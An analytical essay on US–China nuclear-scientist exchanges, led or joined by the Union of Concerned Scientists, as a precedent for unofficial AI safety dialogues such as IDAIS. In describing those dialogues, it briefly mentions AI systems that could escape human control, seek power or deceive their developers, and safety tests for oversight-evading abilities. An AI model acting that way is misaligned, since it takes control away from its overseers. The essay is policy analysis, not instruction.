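# US–China nuclear-scientist exchanges of the Union of Concerned Scientists as a precedent for unofficial AI safety talks

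## The nuclear exchanges and the AI dialogues

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) is an American science advocacy group founded in 1969 by scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Since the early 1990s it has helped bring Chinese and American experts together for unofficial talks on nuclear arms control. In 2023 leading AI scientists from China and the West began similar unofficial meetings on how to keep advanced AI systems safe and under control. Supporters of the AI meetings often cite the nuclear ones as a precedent, arguing that talks between scientists from rival states helped during and after the Cold War and should help again.

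UCS's exchanges are a good test of that argument, mostly because they involved China, while the better-known precedents are Soviet–American. But UCS was only one of several channels, and much of the best evidence about what Chinese and American nuclear experts achieved together comes from the others, so it is important to distinguish UCS's work from theirs.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify these meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between private experts, who may brief their governments afterwards. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials take part in a private capacity, which lets them try out an idea without committing anyone to it.

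The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 is track one. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, though the two governments had already met once about AI, in Geneva in 2024. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the countries would establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits,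 with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The arrangement is thin so far, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, pointed out that the Beijing summit had closed without a formal AI agreement.

The Beijing and Hawaii nuclear dialogues are the clearest example of track 1.5 talks. The two series ran from 2004 to 2019, and the Pentagon funded the US side.

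The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing launched a track two dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. The dialogue has held twelve rounds since, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li published by China Focus. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund it.

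These labels fit the American side better than the Chinese one. A Chinese "private expert" very often works for a state university, a ministry's research institute or a weapons laboratory, so the difference between track two and track 1.5 can come down to how that person chooses to speak that day.

### The Summer Symposium

UCS's main work with China was helping to run the International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs (the Summer Symposium from here on), a training meeting for young arms control researchers. UCS did not start it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (2014), the American physicist Frank von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev were worried that Russia had no younger generation of scientists who knew about arms control. Students and faculty at the Moscow Institute of Physics and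 Technology organised a ten-day meeting in September 1989. Most participants were Soviet or American, with small delegations from Britain and China.

The first meeting consisted largely of lectures by senior people. At Princeton the next year, the organisers began expecting everyone to present their own research, and they have kept that format since. This is probably the most important design choice in the history of the exchanges for building trust. A young Chinese physicist at the Symposium had to present an argument to American and Russian contemporaries and defend it.

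In August 1991, after three meetings with small Chinese delegations, the Chinese participants offered to host, so the 1992 Symposium took place at Fudan University's Center for American Studies in Shanghai. From that meeting on, UCS took a primary role in funding and organising the event. The organisers were drawn to China by the chance to meet "a potential new generation of Chinese public interest scientists".

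The UCS meetings always included participants from countries other than the United States and China. More than 60 researchers attended the 1993 meeting in Boston, which UCS and MIT hosted, and about half of them worked on energy and the environment. The other half, who worked on arms control, came mainly from the United States, Russia and China, but the organisers had also invited people from India, Pakistan, Ukraine, Japan and Germany. From 1994 the meetings dropped energy and the environment and returned to security.

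The Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics hosted the Symposium in Beijing in 1996. Most of the Chinese researchers who attended had not known that others in China were working on similar problems, and by UCS's account the meeting helped to turn them into a community. This is UCS's most specific claim about its effect in China, and it concerns ties among Chinese researchers. Better understanding between Chinese and Americans may well have followed, since it is hard to hold a dialogue with a field that does not yet exist, but that would need separate evidence.

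UCS says that over 500 scientists and researchers of all nationalities have attended the Symposium since 1989. It lists 29 meetings up to 2018, six of them in China, counting Hong Kong. It also credits the Symposium with the creation of the first independent arms control research centre in Russia, the first programme on peace research and education in Pakistan, and the first university-based programme in security and arms control studies in China. These are an organiser's figures and claims about its own event. The Russian centre grew out of the 1989 meeting and existed by the summer of 1991, before UCS took on its main role, so the credit for it belongs to the Symposium's founders. UCS no longer runs the meetings, and by June 2019 the Princeton School on Science and Global Security was organising them.

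### Gregory Kulacki and no first use

From 2002 UCS also had a full-time China specialist, Gregory Kulacki, who trained as a political theorist rather than a physicist. He holds graduate certificates from Fudan, speaks fluent Mandarin, and was China director for a student exchange organisation before he joined UCS, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Gregory Kulacki*. His job was to get experts from the two countries talking about nuclear arms control and space security. He also consulted with government bodies and private organisations on both sides, according to Lawfare's *Gregory Kulacki*. He wrote a great deal, much of it to explain Chinese nuclear and space policy to Americans.

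One of his recurring subjects was no first use, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. China has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States makes no such pledge. Whether American planners believe China affects how they interpret its weapons. If China means the pledge, a programme of mobile missiles helps ensure that enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. A planner who thinks the pledge is propaganda will see the same missiles as preparation to use nuclear weapons first.

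*Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* (Kulacki 2014), a report on a conference in Hangzhou in October 2014, gives a fair picture of what two decades of this activity had produced. According to Kulacki, Chinese presenters restated China's no-first-use policy and gave no sign that it was about to change. Technical experts from both countries presented early work on ways to track nuclear warheads without revealing their design, which inspectors would need if China ever joined negotiations on deep cuts. Kulacki was struck by the number of young Chinese scientists there. He traced their presence to the 1990s, when American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur spent fairly small sums on training a few arms control specialists in the Chinese weapons laboratories. Those specialists rose through the bureaucracy and later built on the work with Chinese money.

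Kulacki, a UCS employee, noted that many of the people at Hangzhou had attended the Summer Symposium at some point. But the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex, set the agenda together with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. So even by Kulacki's account, and he had every reason to be generous to the Symposium, it was one influence among several. The alumni's attendance at Hangzhou is decent evidence that they stayed in the field, but not that the Symposium changed what any of them thought.

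### The other nuclear channels

Three other channels connected Chinese and American nuclear experts in the same decades. The first linked the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) with its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control (CSGAC). The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky opened the conversation for CISAC in 1988, and CSGAC dates from 1991. The second, the laboratory-to-laboratory programme, connected the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories directly until it collapsed at the end of the 1990s. The third, the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, came later.

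| Channel | Sponsor | Participants | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Symposium | Host universities, with UCS as a main organiser and fundraiser from 1992 | Young researchers from many countries | From 1989 |
| CISAC–CSGAC | US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterpart group | Senior scientists and former officials | From 1991 |
| Laboratory-to-laboratory programme | US Department of Energy and the Chinese weapons laboratories | Weapons laboratory scientists | Mid-1990s to about 1999 |
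| Beijing and Hawaii dialogues | The Pentagon, on the US side | Scholars and former officials, with serving officials in a private capacity | 2004 to 2019 |

UCS stands out among these exchanges because the people it reached were young and it was distant from government. The laboratory programme was hardly unofficial, since its participants were government weapons scientists who needed government permission to meet. Its results, such as joint work on securing nuclear material, are weak evidence of what a private group can do on its own.

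### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most prominent of the AI meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

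There have been five sessions. The organisers date the first to 31 October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, on the eve of the British government's AI Safety Summit. In a joint statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants warned that future systems "may escape human control altogether" and called on governments to rein in reckless competition.

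The second session, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, is the most cited. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group, and the participants agreed on a set of red lines, proposing that nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

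In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the group described AI safety as a "global public good" and asked states for emergency preparedness agreements, a framework requiring developers to demonstrate safety, and research into ways to verify developers' and states' claims. The Shanghai session of 22 to 25 July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers.

The latest session took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) carries the full text of its statement, which is about misuse. The signatories expected that within a year non-state groups with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

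IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, though it doesn't fit the category perfectly. The signatories at Venice included a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed at three of the sessions.

### The argument from precedent

When supporters of IDAIS cite a precedent, it is usually the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the nuclear danger. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels makes the comparison at length. He credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice session and also helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua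 dialogue, so he is not a disinterested judge. The scientists in Beijing also invoked the Cold War, writing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

Neither Gardels nor the IDAIS organisers mention UCS, and there is no reason to think that IDAIS descends from it. IDAIS gathers eminent people for a few days to agree on a text, which makes it much closer to Pugwash or CISAC than to the UCS Symposium, a summer school where doctoral students present their work. An AI version of the Symposium would be for people about thirty years younger than those at IDAIS.

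Still, the argument has the same shape whichever nuclear exchange one puts into it. It needs three premises:

1. The exchanges built understanding between experts on the two sides.
2. That understanding reached governments.
3. AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the same method to work.

Experts can come to understand each other very well while their governments take no notice, so that the meetings do little beyond educating those who attend. Li's essay in China Focus describes the AI dialogues in roughly these terms. Li argues that the American researchers who attend them work largely apart from the analysts who brief Congress on AI. Li also doubted that the Trump administration would agree to any bilateral framework on AI, but the announcement of September 2026 has made that doubt out of date. Still, an official dialogue that follows seven years of unofficial ones is not necessarily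 a result of them.

The similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is harder to judge, because some differences make the AI talks harder and others make them easier. States own nuclear weapons and employ the people who design them, so a Chinese weapons scientist who changed his mind at a conference already worked for the state that controlled the weapons. Companies build the leading AI systems, so IDAIS has brought some of them into its talks. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher from the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice. This is a start, though a researcher's signature does not bind the company. The AI scientists may have an easier task when they discuss criminals and terrorists, who might attack either country. These were the main worry of the scientists in London, whereas American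 and Chinese nuclear experts met to discuss weapons that their countries aimed at each other.

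## Trust between experts working for rival states

People who run unofficial dialogues nearly always say that the meetings build trust, but they can mean different things by it. An American physicist may come to trust a Chinese counterpart personally, believing that the counterpart knows the subject and speaks sincerely. The physicist may believe what the Chinese government says, for example in its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Or the physicist may have confidence in a claim because an inspector or an instrument can check it, which hardly depends on anyone's honesty.

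Experts can also learn a lot from a dialogue without trusting each other. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has funded several US–China dialogues, notes that participants learn from who attends a meeting and who defers to whom. They may even learn that the other side is dishonest, which lowers trust but is useful to know.

Scientists in the nuclear exchanges came to trust one another a good deal, but they had very little trust in the other state's assurances. Their work on verification got as far as research, training and a joint project on guarding nuclear material.

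### Panofsky in Beijing, 1988

The best-documented case is the start of the CISAC talks, in which UCS had no part. The historian Wang reconstructed it in *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) from Wolfgang Panofsky's diary and later Chinese memoirs.

Panofsky had worked on the Manhattan Project, directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and advised the US government on arms control. He was also the Chinese government's official adviser on the Beijing Electron–Positron Collider, a particle physics research machine. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate at Columbia University, had recommended him for the job. So when Panofsky arrived in Beijing in May 1988, he had a reason to be there unrelated to weapons, and Chinese physicists had known him for years.

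The Chinese Academy of Sciences at first replied that, as a civilian body, it was the wrong partner for talks on nuclear arms. But the presidents of the two academies arranged a meeting for 23 May, and Panofsky called the guest list "somewhat frightening" in his diary. About 30 people came, most of them from the weapons programme, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of its nuclear tests. The only other American in the room was an undergraduate Panofsky had recruited to take notes.

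Panofsky described how CISAC already worked with Soviet scientists. The meetings were private, with no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, but CISAC kept American officials informed. The Chinese side first asked where the committee's budget came from, and Panofsky answered that it came from private foundations and accumulated funds. He then criticised American nuclear doctrine for driving up the number of weapons. The Chinese speakers explained their own government's policy, and none of them openly questioned it.

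Zhu Guangya, who was the technical leader of the Chinese bomb project and whose support Panofsky most needed, stayed away. Lee got the two together for lunch the next day. Zhu spoke of "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best. Lee also vouched for Panofsky in a letter to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over nuclear policy. He mentioned that Panofsky had once come to work in Beijing three months after heart surgery.

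A CISAC delegation returned for a formal meeting on 7 and 8 October, this time with six Chinese participants and an interpreter. The American ambassador had warned Panofsky that the Chinese might fill the time with prepared papers to avoid discussion, and discussion did prove hard to sustain. But some exchanges were specific. Hu Side, from the institute that designed China's warheads, explained why he saw little value in a treaty banning only tests above ten kilotons. The difficult part of a hydrogen bomb is the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest, and its yield is usually below that limit. Arguments like this build personal trust between weapons designers because the listener can judge them on their merits.

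The Americans also heard in private conversations that China had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. Both sides agreed to continue, and CSGAC was founded in 1991 with Zhu as chairman.

Zhu's assistant, Zou Yunhua, later credited the exchange's success to Lee's friendship with Zhu and Panofsky's work for Chinese science. But He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had worked on the bombs, disagreed with Panofsky about reprocessing, which extracts usable material from spent nuclear fuel. He suspected that Panofsky opposed it partly to protect the market for American fuel.

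### Approval from above

Panofsky did not know how closely Zhu was managing the Chinese side, which Hu Side described in 2012, the year after Zhu's death. Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, before the talks could open. During the October meeting, Hu and his colleagues reported to Zhu every night, and Zhu suggested questions for them to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky tried to tell Zhu how the talks had gone, but Zhu, who had already heard the details, seemed uninterested in them.

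This makes sincerity harder to judge. A question that sounded like Hu's own curiosity may have come from Zhu the night before, and the hint about softer conditions may have been a candid remark or an approved message. An approved message was arguably more useful to CISAC, since it would show that people with authority were willing to change their position. The Americans also talked to their government. Before the October trip, they spent a day preparing in Washington, and State Department officials briefed them.

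The two groups were still very unequal in their independence from government. CISAC was privately funded, and its members could attack their own government's policy. Every member of CSGAC was a government employee, even after the group moved under a nominally non-governmental association. In May, one of the Chinese participants had asked whether they would still be speaking as independent scientists if they took government money for the meetings. Panofsky replied that he had met the same imbalance with the Soviets, and that informal discussions were valuable anyway as long as both sides could brief their governments.

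He seems to have been right. Confidentiality and technical subjects let the Chinese speak as specialists without committing the state, and because of Zhu's rank, what his colleagues learned went straight to the people running the weapons programme. Those people badly wanted the information, so they had good reason to talk to CISAC whether or not they trusted it. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping had overruled them and ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly because of international pressure. They concluded that foreign politics could upset their work at any time, and they expected the United States to push for a complete test ban.

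### Training and confidence

Li (2011), in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*, thought expertise was the main reason Chinese weapons scientists kept coming to meetings for decades. Personal friendships at the top don't explain it. When the weapons institutes first sent people abroad in the late 1980s, the scientists joined only the more technical discussions, such as those on the consequences of nuclear war or how to verify reductions. They could argue with graphs and formulas, as they would at any scientific conference, and friendships grew out of that. The institutes then sent younger scientists to train at American universities, at the Sandia weapons laboratory and at UCS.

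Li compared these institutes with the Second Artillery, the force that operated China's land-based missiles. Both held sensitive secrets and had faced foreign pressure to talk, but the scientists took part readily and the officers did not. Li argued that expertise could explain this difference, since secrecy and pressure were common to both. Comparing two organisations can't prove this, because missile officers answer to a military chain of command and might be cautious however well trained they were. But the missile force did change as Li's account would predict. It first sent foreign affairs officers to watch track 1.5 meetings, then sent strategy teachers from its own colleges, and eventually let them join the discussion.

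The confidence Li described is mostly an institution's confidence in its own experts. An institution that expects them to lose the argument or give something away will keep them at home.

Trust between experts is the best argument for the Summer Symposium, which supported early-career researchers. The UCS physicist Wright (2012) writes in *24th International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* that one of its goals was to build a community of experts who knew each other personally as well as professionally. Wright or his colleague Lisbeth Gronlund had attended every meeting since 1989. The organisers also helped more than two dozen scientists from China, Russia and four other countries spend time as research fellows at UCS and several American universities.

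CISAC reached the head of the Chinese weapons complex within a year, while the Symposium had to wait for a doctoral student to become influential. According to Li, most of the Chinese scientists who had trained abroad were playing important roles in nuclear dialogues by 2011. UCS can claim some of the credit, along with Princeton, MIT, Stanford, the University of Maryland and Sandia, but nobody has determined how much.

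### The other state's word

Two decades of contact did not persuade Americans to believe the Chinese government. At a 2011 event, Gregory Kulacki of UCS said that American analysts still discounted China's no-first-use pledge, and that Chinese participants resented the suspicion and blamed it on American arrogance (Carnegie Endowment, *Making U.S. Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective*, 2011). Chinese experts were suspicious too. Santoro recalled in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) that in the early rounds of the unofficial talks they mostly recited prepared points, including that US missile defences showed the United States wanted "absolute security" for itself.

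Friendlier meetings did not fix this. Pacific Forum's *The Tenth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* describes a cordial track 1.5 meeting at which the Chinese could not or would not say how many nuclear weapons would be "enough". The Americans asked because they feared that China might rush to match them if they and Russia cut their arsenals. At informal talks in 2024, Chinese delegates gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but even an expert who is sincere about his government's policy may be unable to guarantee it. Even Founders Pledge, which helped pay for those talks, cautioned against taking such claims at face value.

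Verification could have made up for the lack of trust, but the exchanges made little progress on it. The laboratory-to-laboratory programme made the most. Wang describes how American laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software for a joint demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material. This was useful against theft, but American planners could not use it to learn how many warheads China had.

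### Joint statements and private talks

The AI scientists have taken nearly the opposite approach to publicity from CISAC. Participants at the London session of IDAIS drafted and signed a public statement in three days. Panofsky had told his Chinese hosts that groups such as Pugwash existed partly to influence public opinion, but that CISAC must not try to do so, because people would then speak less frankly.

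Guest, Aird and Heide argued in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) that a public statement lets everyone know that experts in both countries are worried. This could help prevent each country from neglecting safety because it assumes that the other will. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Founders Pledge adds that joint statements may put more pressure on governments and ease the fear that one country is tricking the other into slowing down.

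But a joint statement can contain only what every signatory can safely say in public. Such a statement would have had to leave out Panofsky's attack on American doctrine and the hint about China's softer conditions. Spending time on wording also turns a discussion into a negotiation, which Guest and colleagues wanted organisers to avoid.

Privacy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the talks achieved anything. Wang found the effect of the CISAC exchange hard to gauge even with Panofsky's diary. Secret meetings can also look like plots. Guest and colleagues note that Paul Berg invited journalists to the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering and believed that their presence had made its recommendations more legitimate.

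Unofficial talks could allow participants to use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the organisers could consider publishing a summary at the end. This seems sensible for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), provided that the scientists get enough time to talk before they start to draft.

### Professors and companies

A harder problem for IDAIS is that its most prominent members do not build the leading AI systems. Bengio, Yao and Hinton are academics, in much the same position as Panofsky, an eminent scientist with good contacts and no responsibility for his country's weapons. The 1988 meetings were valuable because the Chinese participants designed their country's bombs and reported to the man in charge of them. CISAC also had its own bomb designer, Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

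AI has no exact equivalent of Zhu Guangya, who had both expertise and authority. Xiao Qian, who works on the Tsinghua side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) explains that companies, universities and specialist safety groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and handle a national crisis. A professor also may not know what a company is currently training.

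The company employees who signed in Beijing and Venice help a little, but personal trust in them can backfire. Guest and colleagues warned that if a company acts against the views its researcher expressed at a dialogue, the other participants may feel deceived unless they already knew how little influence the researcher had. The nearest AI equivalent of October 1988 would be a meeting of the people who run training and safety at the leading Chinese and American developers, with permission from their employers and probably their governments.

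### Shared interests and proof

R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, said it rested on mutual interest and that the US and Chinese governments did not trust each other on AI, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The American participants do not claim to have built trust between the two countries. Both countries fear that AI could start a conflict neither wants or help terrorists make biological weapons. The dialogue lets their experts try out ideas that either government can later disown.

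This fits the nuclear record fairly well. Zhu's colleagues came because they needed to know what might happen to their testing programme, though personal trust in Panofsky made CISAC an acceptable way to find out. Xiao considers trust slightly more necessary, and thinks official talks will probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to progress. Xiao also says that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and wants meetings in third countries where attending would not endanger anyone's future travel.

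Participants in a separate track two dialogue have looked for ways to build confidence through verification instead of trust. They acted out an incident in which one country's AI weapon kills a pilot from the other, and the first country says that the algorithm malfunctioned. They quickly saw that nobody would believe it, a former senior US official explained in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. So they began to draft standards for testing such weapons in advance and for investigating accidents afterwards. If both militaries adopted the standards, a country could offer evidence that an incident was accidental. This is probably the most promising result of the AI dialogues so far, though getting an army to follow the standards would be much harder than drafting them.

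### The risk of leaks

Some people worry that safety talks will give away how to build more powerful AI. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two risks. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, or they might reveal how capable their own country's systems already are.

This is difficult to avoid entirely, because safety research and capability research overlap. Founders Pledge gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make the model both safer and more useful. Some participants may also attend to collect intelligence. The former official in the Thailand dialogue assumed this and did not mind, since a spy's report would get the American message to Beijing faster. That attitude makes sense for reassurances but not for technical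 secrets.

Guest and colleagues thought that the danger of leaking ideas to a rival at a dialogue was real but easy to exaggerate. Researchers who want to share an idea can already publish it, and those who want to keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too. There are also more direct ways to acquire a rival's abilities. In 2026 people in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs and doesn't require attending a conference. The dispute could still make companies more nervous about letting their engineers attend one.

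IAPS proposed subjects that it considered both valuable and unlikely to leak much:

- How developers manage risk, for example through outside audits and through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- What each country has learned from regulating AI, and which risks need international agreements or red lines.
- How to keep dangerous AI from spreading, including norms about what researchers should publish.
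- Safety methods that add little to a system's abilities, such as ways to detect unusual behaviour or to stop a system from seeking power.
- How to govern safety tests, with technical detail only on tests for abilities that would help a system to escape human oversight.

IAPS also included possible routes to catastrophic misuse on its list. A general warning about these looks safe, but a detailed account of how someone might use AI to attack a power grid or make a pathogen could help an attacker. Since misuse was the subject of the London session, IDAIS will have to decide how much detail its scientists can share.

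## Translating nuclear doctrine and AI terms

Experts who trust each other can still misunderstand each other, especially through an interpreter. If a translator chooses the wrong word, for example, an American might think a Chinese general has threatened a first strike. A better translation can correct that mistake, but it can only make it easier to see disagreements that remain when both sides understand each other. The American might know that the general has promised never to strike first, but doubt that China would keep that promise if it were losing a war.

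Chinese and American nuclear experts had both problems and often mistook one for the other.

### The nuclear glossary of 2008

CISAC and its Chinese counterpart, CSGAC, had been meeting for almost 20 years when they published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (National Academies, 2008). According to its preface, the two groups had long-standing personal relationships but kept running into "differing interpretations of terms". They took up the idea of a glossary in April 2006. The Chinese side drew up a first list, the two teams worked on it by email and in joint meetings, and they settled the text, with roughly 1,000 terms, in November 2007.

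Most of the terms needed only a translation. Some also needed a definition, because a word with one meaning in one language had several possible equivalents in the other. The hardest terms had several meanings in one language. "Active defence", for example, has three entries. In Chinese military strategy it means striking only after the enemy has struck, though the response can include offensive operations. In American usage it means limited attacks to keep an enemy out of a contested area. Missile defence specialists use it to mean shooting down incoming missiles. According to Kulacki's *Chickens Talking With Ducks* (2011), some American analysts had interpreted China's "active defence" as an intention to strike first.

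Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) describes how the teams also argued over "assassin's mace". American strategists used this phrase for a supposed Chinese plan to defeat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese team dismissed it as American jargon until the Americans pointed out that former Chinese president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech. The two teams then defined it as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly and, metaphorically, as a special skill used at a critical moment, without mentioning the supposed Chinese plan.

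The most important term the American and Chinese teams failed to agree on was "limited deterrence". American analysts used it to mean a policy of preparing to fight and win a nuclear war by striking the enemy's forces, either first or in retaliation. They contrasted it with "minimal deterrence", in which a country keeps enough weapons to retaliate against an enemy's cities, leaders or economy. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist on the American team, had found the term "limited deterrence" in Chinese military texts and built an interpretation of Chinese policy on it. The Chinese team accepted that the term appeared in some texts, but said that it was not authoritative and that the American definition did not describe China's policy.

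"Limited deterrence" is in the glossary's index, but the American and Chinese teams never agreed on what it meant. In principle, they could have defined it without deciding whether China followed it. But the term was not part of the older vocabulary of US–Soviet arms control, and Americans used it mainly to argue that China followed such a doctrine. If the Chinese scientists had accepted the definition, they would have come close to conceding that claim.

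The National Academies say the glossary led to an official one, which the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented in 2015. The Academies sponsored the project they are describing, but their account is plausible. The credit belongs to CISAC and CSGAC, since UCS had no part in the glossary.

### Weishe and ezhi

UCS showed why a good glossary might not be enough. The Chinese experts who worked on the glossary translate "deterrence" as *weishe*. Kulacki read a classified textbook that the Second Artillery, China's missile force, used to train its officers, and found that it used *ezhi* for deterrence and *weishe* for coercion. Deterrence discourages an enemy from doing something, whereas coercion uses threats to make an enemy do something, such as stop an attack that has already begun.

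Suppose a Chinese diplomat says, "Our nuclear weapons are for *weishe*," meaning that they exist to discourage an attack. A translator who had learned the word from the missile force's textbook would write that the weapons are for coercion, and the diplomat would appear to have admitted what China had always denied. Conversely, if an officer writes that the missile force should practise *weishe* during a conventional war, a translator using the 2008 glossary would write "deterrence", which sounds much milder than what the officer meant.

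Something similar seems to have happened in January 2011, when a Japanese news agency reported on the same textbook. Kulacki translates the passage at issue as a "lowering of the nuclear coercion threshold". American strategists use "a low nuclear threshold" to mean a readiness to use nuclear weapons early, and the press widely reported that China might threaten to strike first. According to Kulacki, the lowest threshold in the textbook is publicly announcing the targets China intends to hit, and the next step is preparing a retaliatory strike.

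China had two vocabularies because its civilian experts and the Second Artillery never worked together on terminology. The civilian experts had borrowed their terms from abroad so that they could talk to foreigners, at about the same time as the Second Artillery was writing its training materials. The glossary project did not bring the two groups together either. Its lists of authors and reviewers include many weapons scientists and a researcher from the military's armaments department, but nobody from the Second Artillery.

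"Strategic" and "parity" caused similar trouble. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy* says that Americans often use "strategic" to mean nuclear, while the Chinese military uses it to mean critical. So when a Chinese manual says all missile operations have "strategic significance", an American could wrongly conclude that they are all nuclear. "Parity" is even easier to misread. Chinese participants in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues explained that their military's official dictionary defines it as each side being vulnerable to the other, whatever the number of weapons, so a Chinese officer could want parity with the United States without wanting to match its arsenal.

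### Kulacki's argument

Kulacki thought American analysts had built a theory of Chinese policy on this confusion. They didn't believe China's no-first-use pledge, so they assumed the Chinese experts they met either could not or would not tell them the truth. They searched Chinese military writing for authors who thought more like them. They found an unfamiliar vocabulary, and some concluded that China had one policy for diplomacy and a secret one for war. The Obama administration pressed to meet the leaders of the Second Artillery, expecting them to be more candid.

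The textbook was a good test of this theory. The military's own press had published it in 2004 for the officers who would operate the missiles, and the military had no reason to use it to reassure foreigners. If China had a secret policy of using nuclear weapons first, those officers would need to train for it.

Kulacki found no such policy in its 409 pages. The text describes a nuclear force that is very small compared with those of China's likely enemies. The force is kept off alert, with most warheads stored some distance from the missiles, which slows a launch but makes the warheads harder to destroy. The text assumes that the missile force will have suffered a nuclear attack before it fires, and it puts the word "retaliatory" before every mention of a Chinese nuclear strike. It also states explicitly that the missile force can launch nuclear weapons only after an enemy has used them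 against China, and only on the leadership's orders.

Kulacki concluded that China used two sets of terms for one policy. He advised the Americans to stop trying to choose whom China sent to the talks and to ask why the Chinese valued a no-first-use pledge so highly. He advised the Chinese to recognise how hard Americans found it to set aside their experience with the Soviet Union, which had made the same pledge.

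This is probably the UCS China project's best work on nuclear doctrine. Kulacki read the Chinese text closely and conducted interviews in Beijing, where Chinese participants in the talks told him they had not coordinated their terms with the missile force. The exchanges helped make this research possible, but it was one analyst's work rather than a joint effort by the two sides.

### Objections to Kulacki

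The textbook is strong evidence that the missile force was not training for a first strike, but much weaker evidence of what China would do in a war. It repeatedly leaves nuclear policy to the country's leaders. Kulacki used this to show that the Second Artillery had no policy of its own, but it also means that the textbook does not bind those leaders. They could abandon the no-first-use pledge in a crisis, even if their officers had sincerely trained to respect it.

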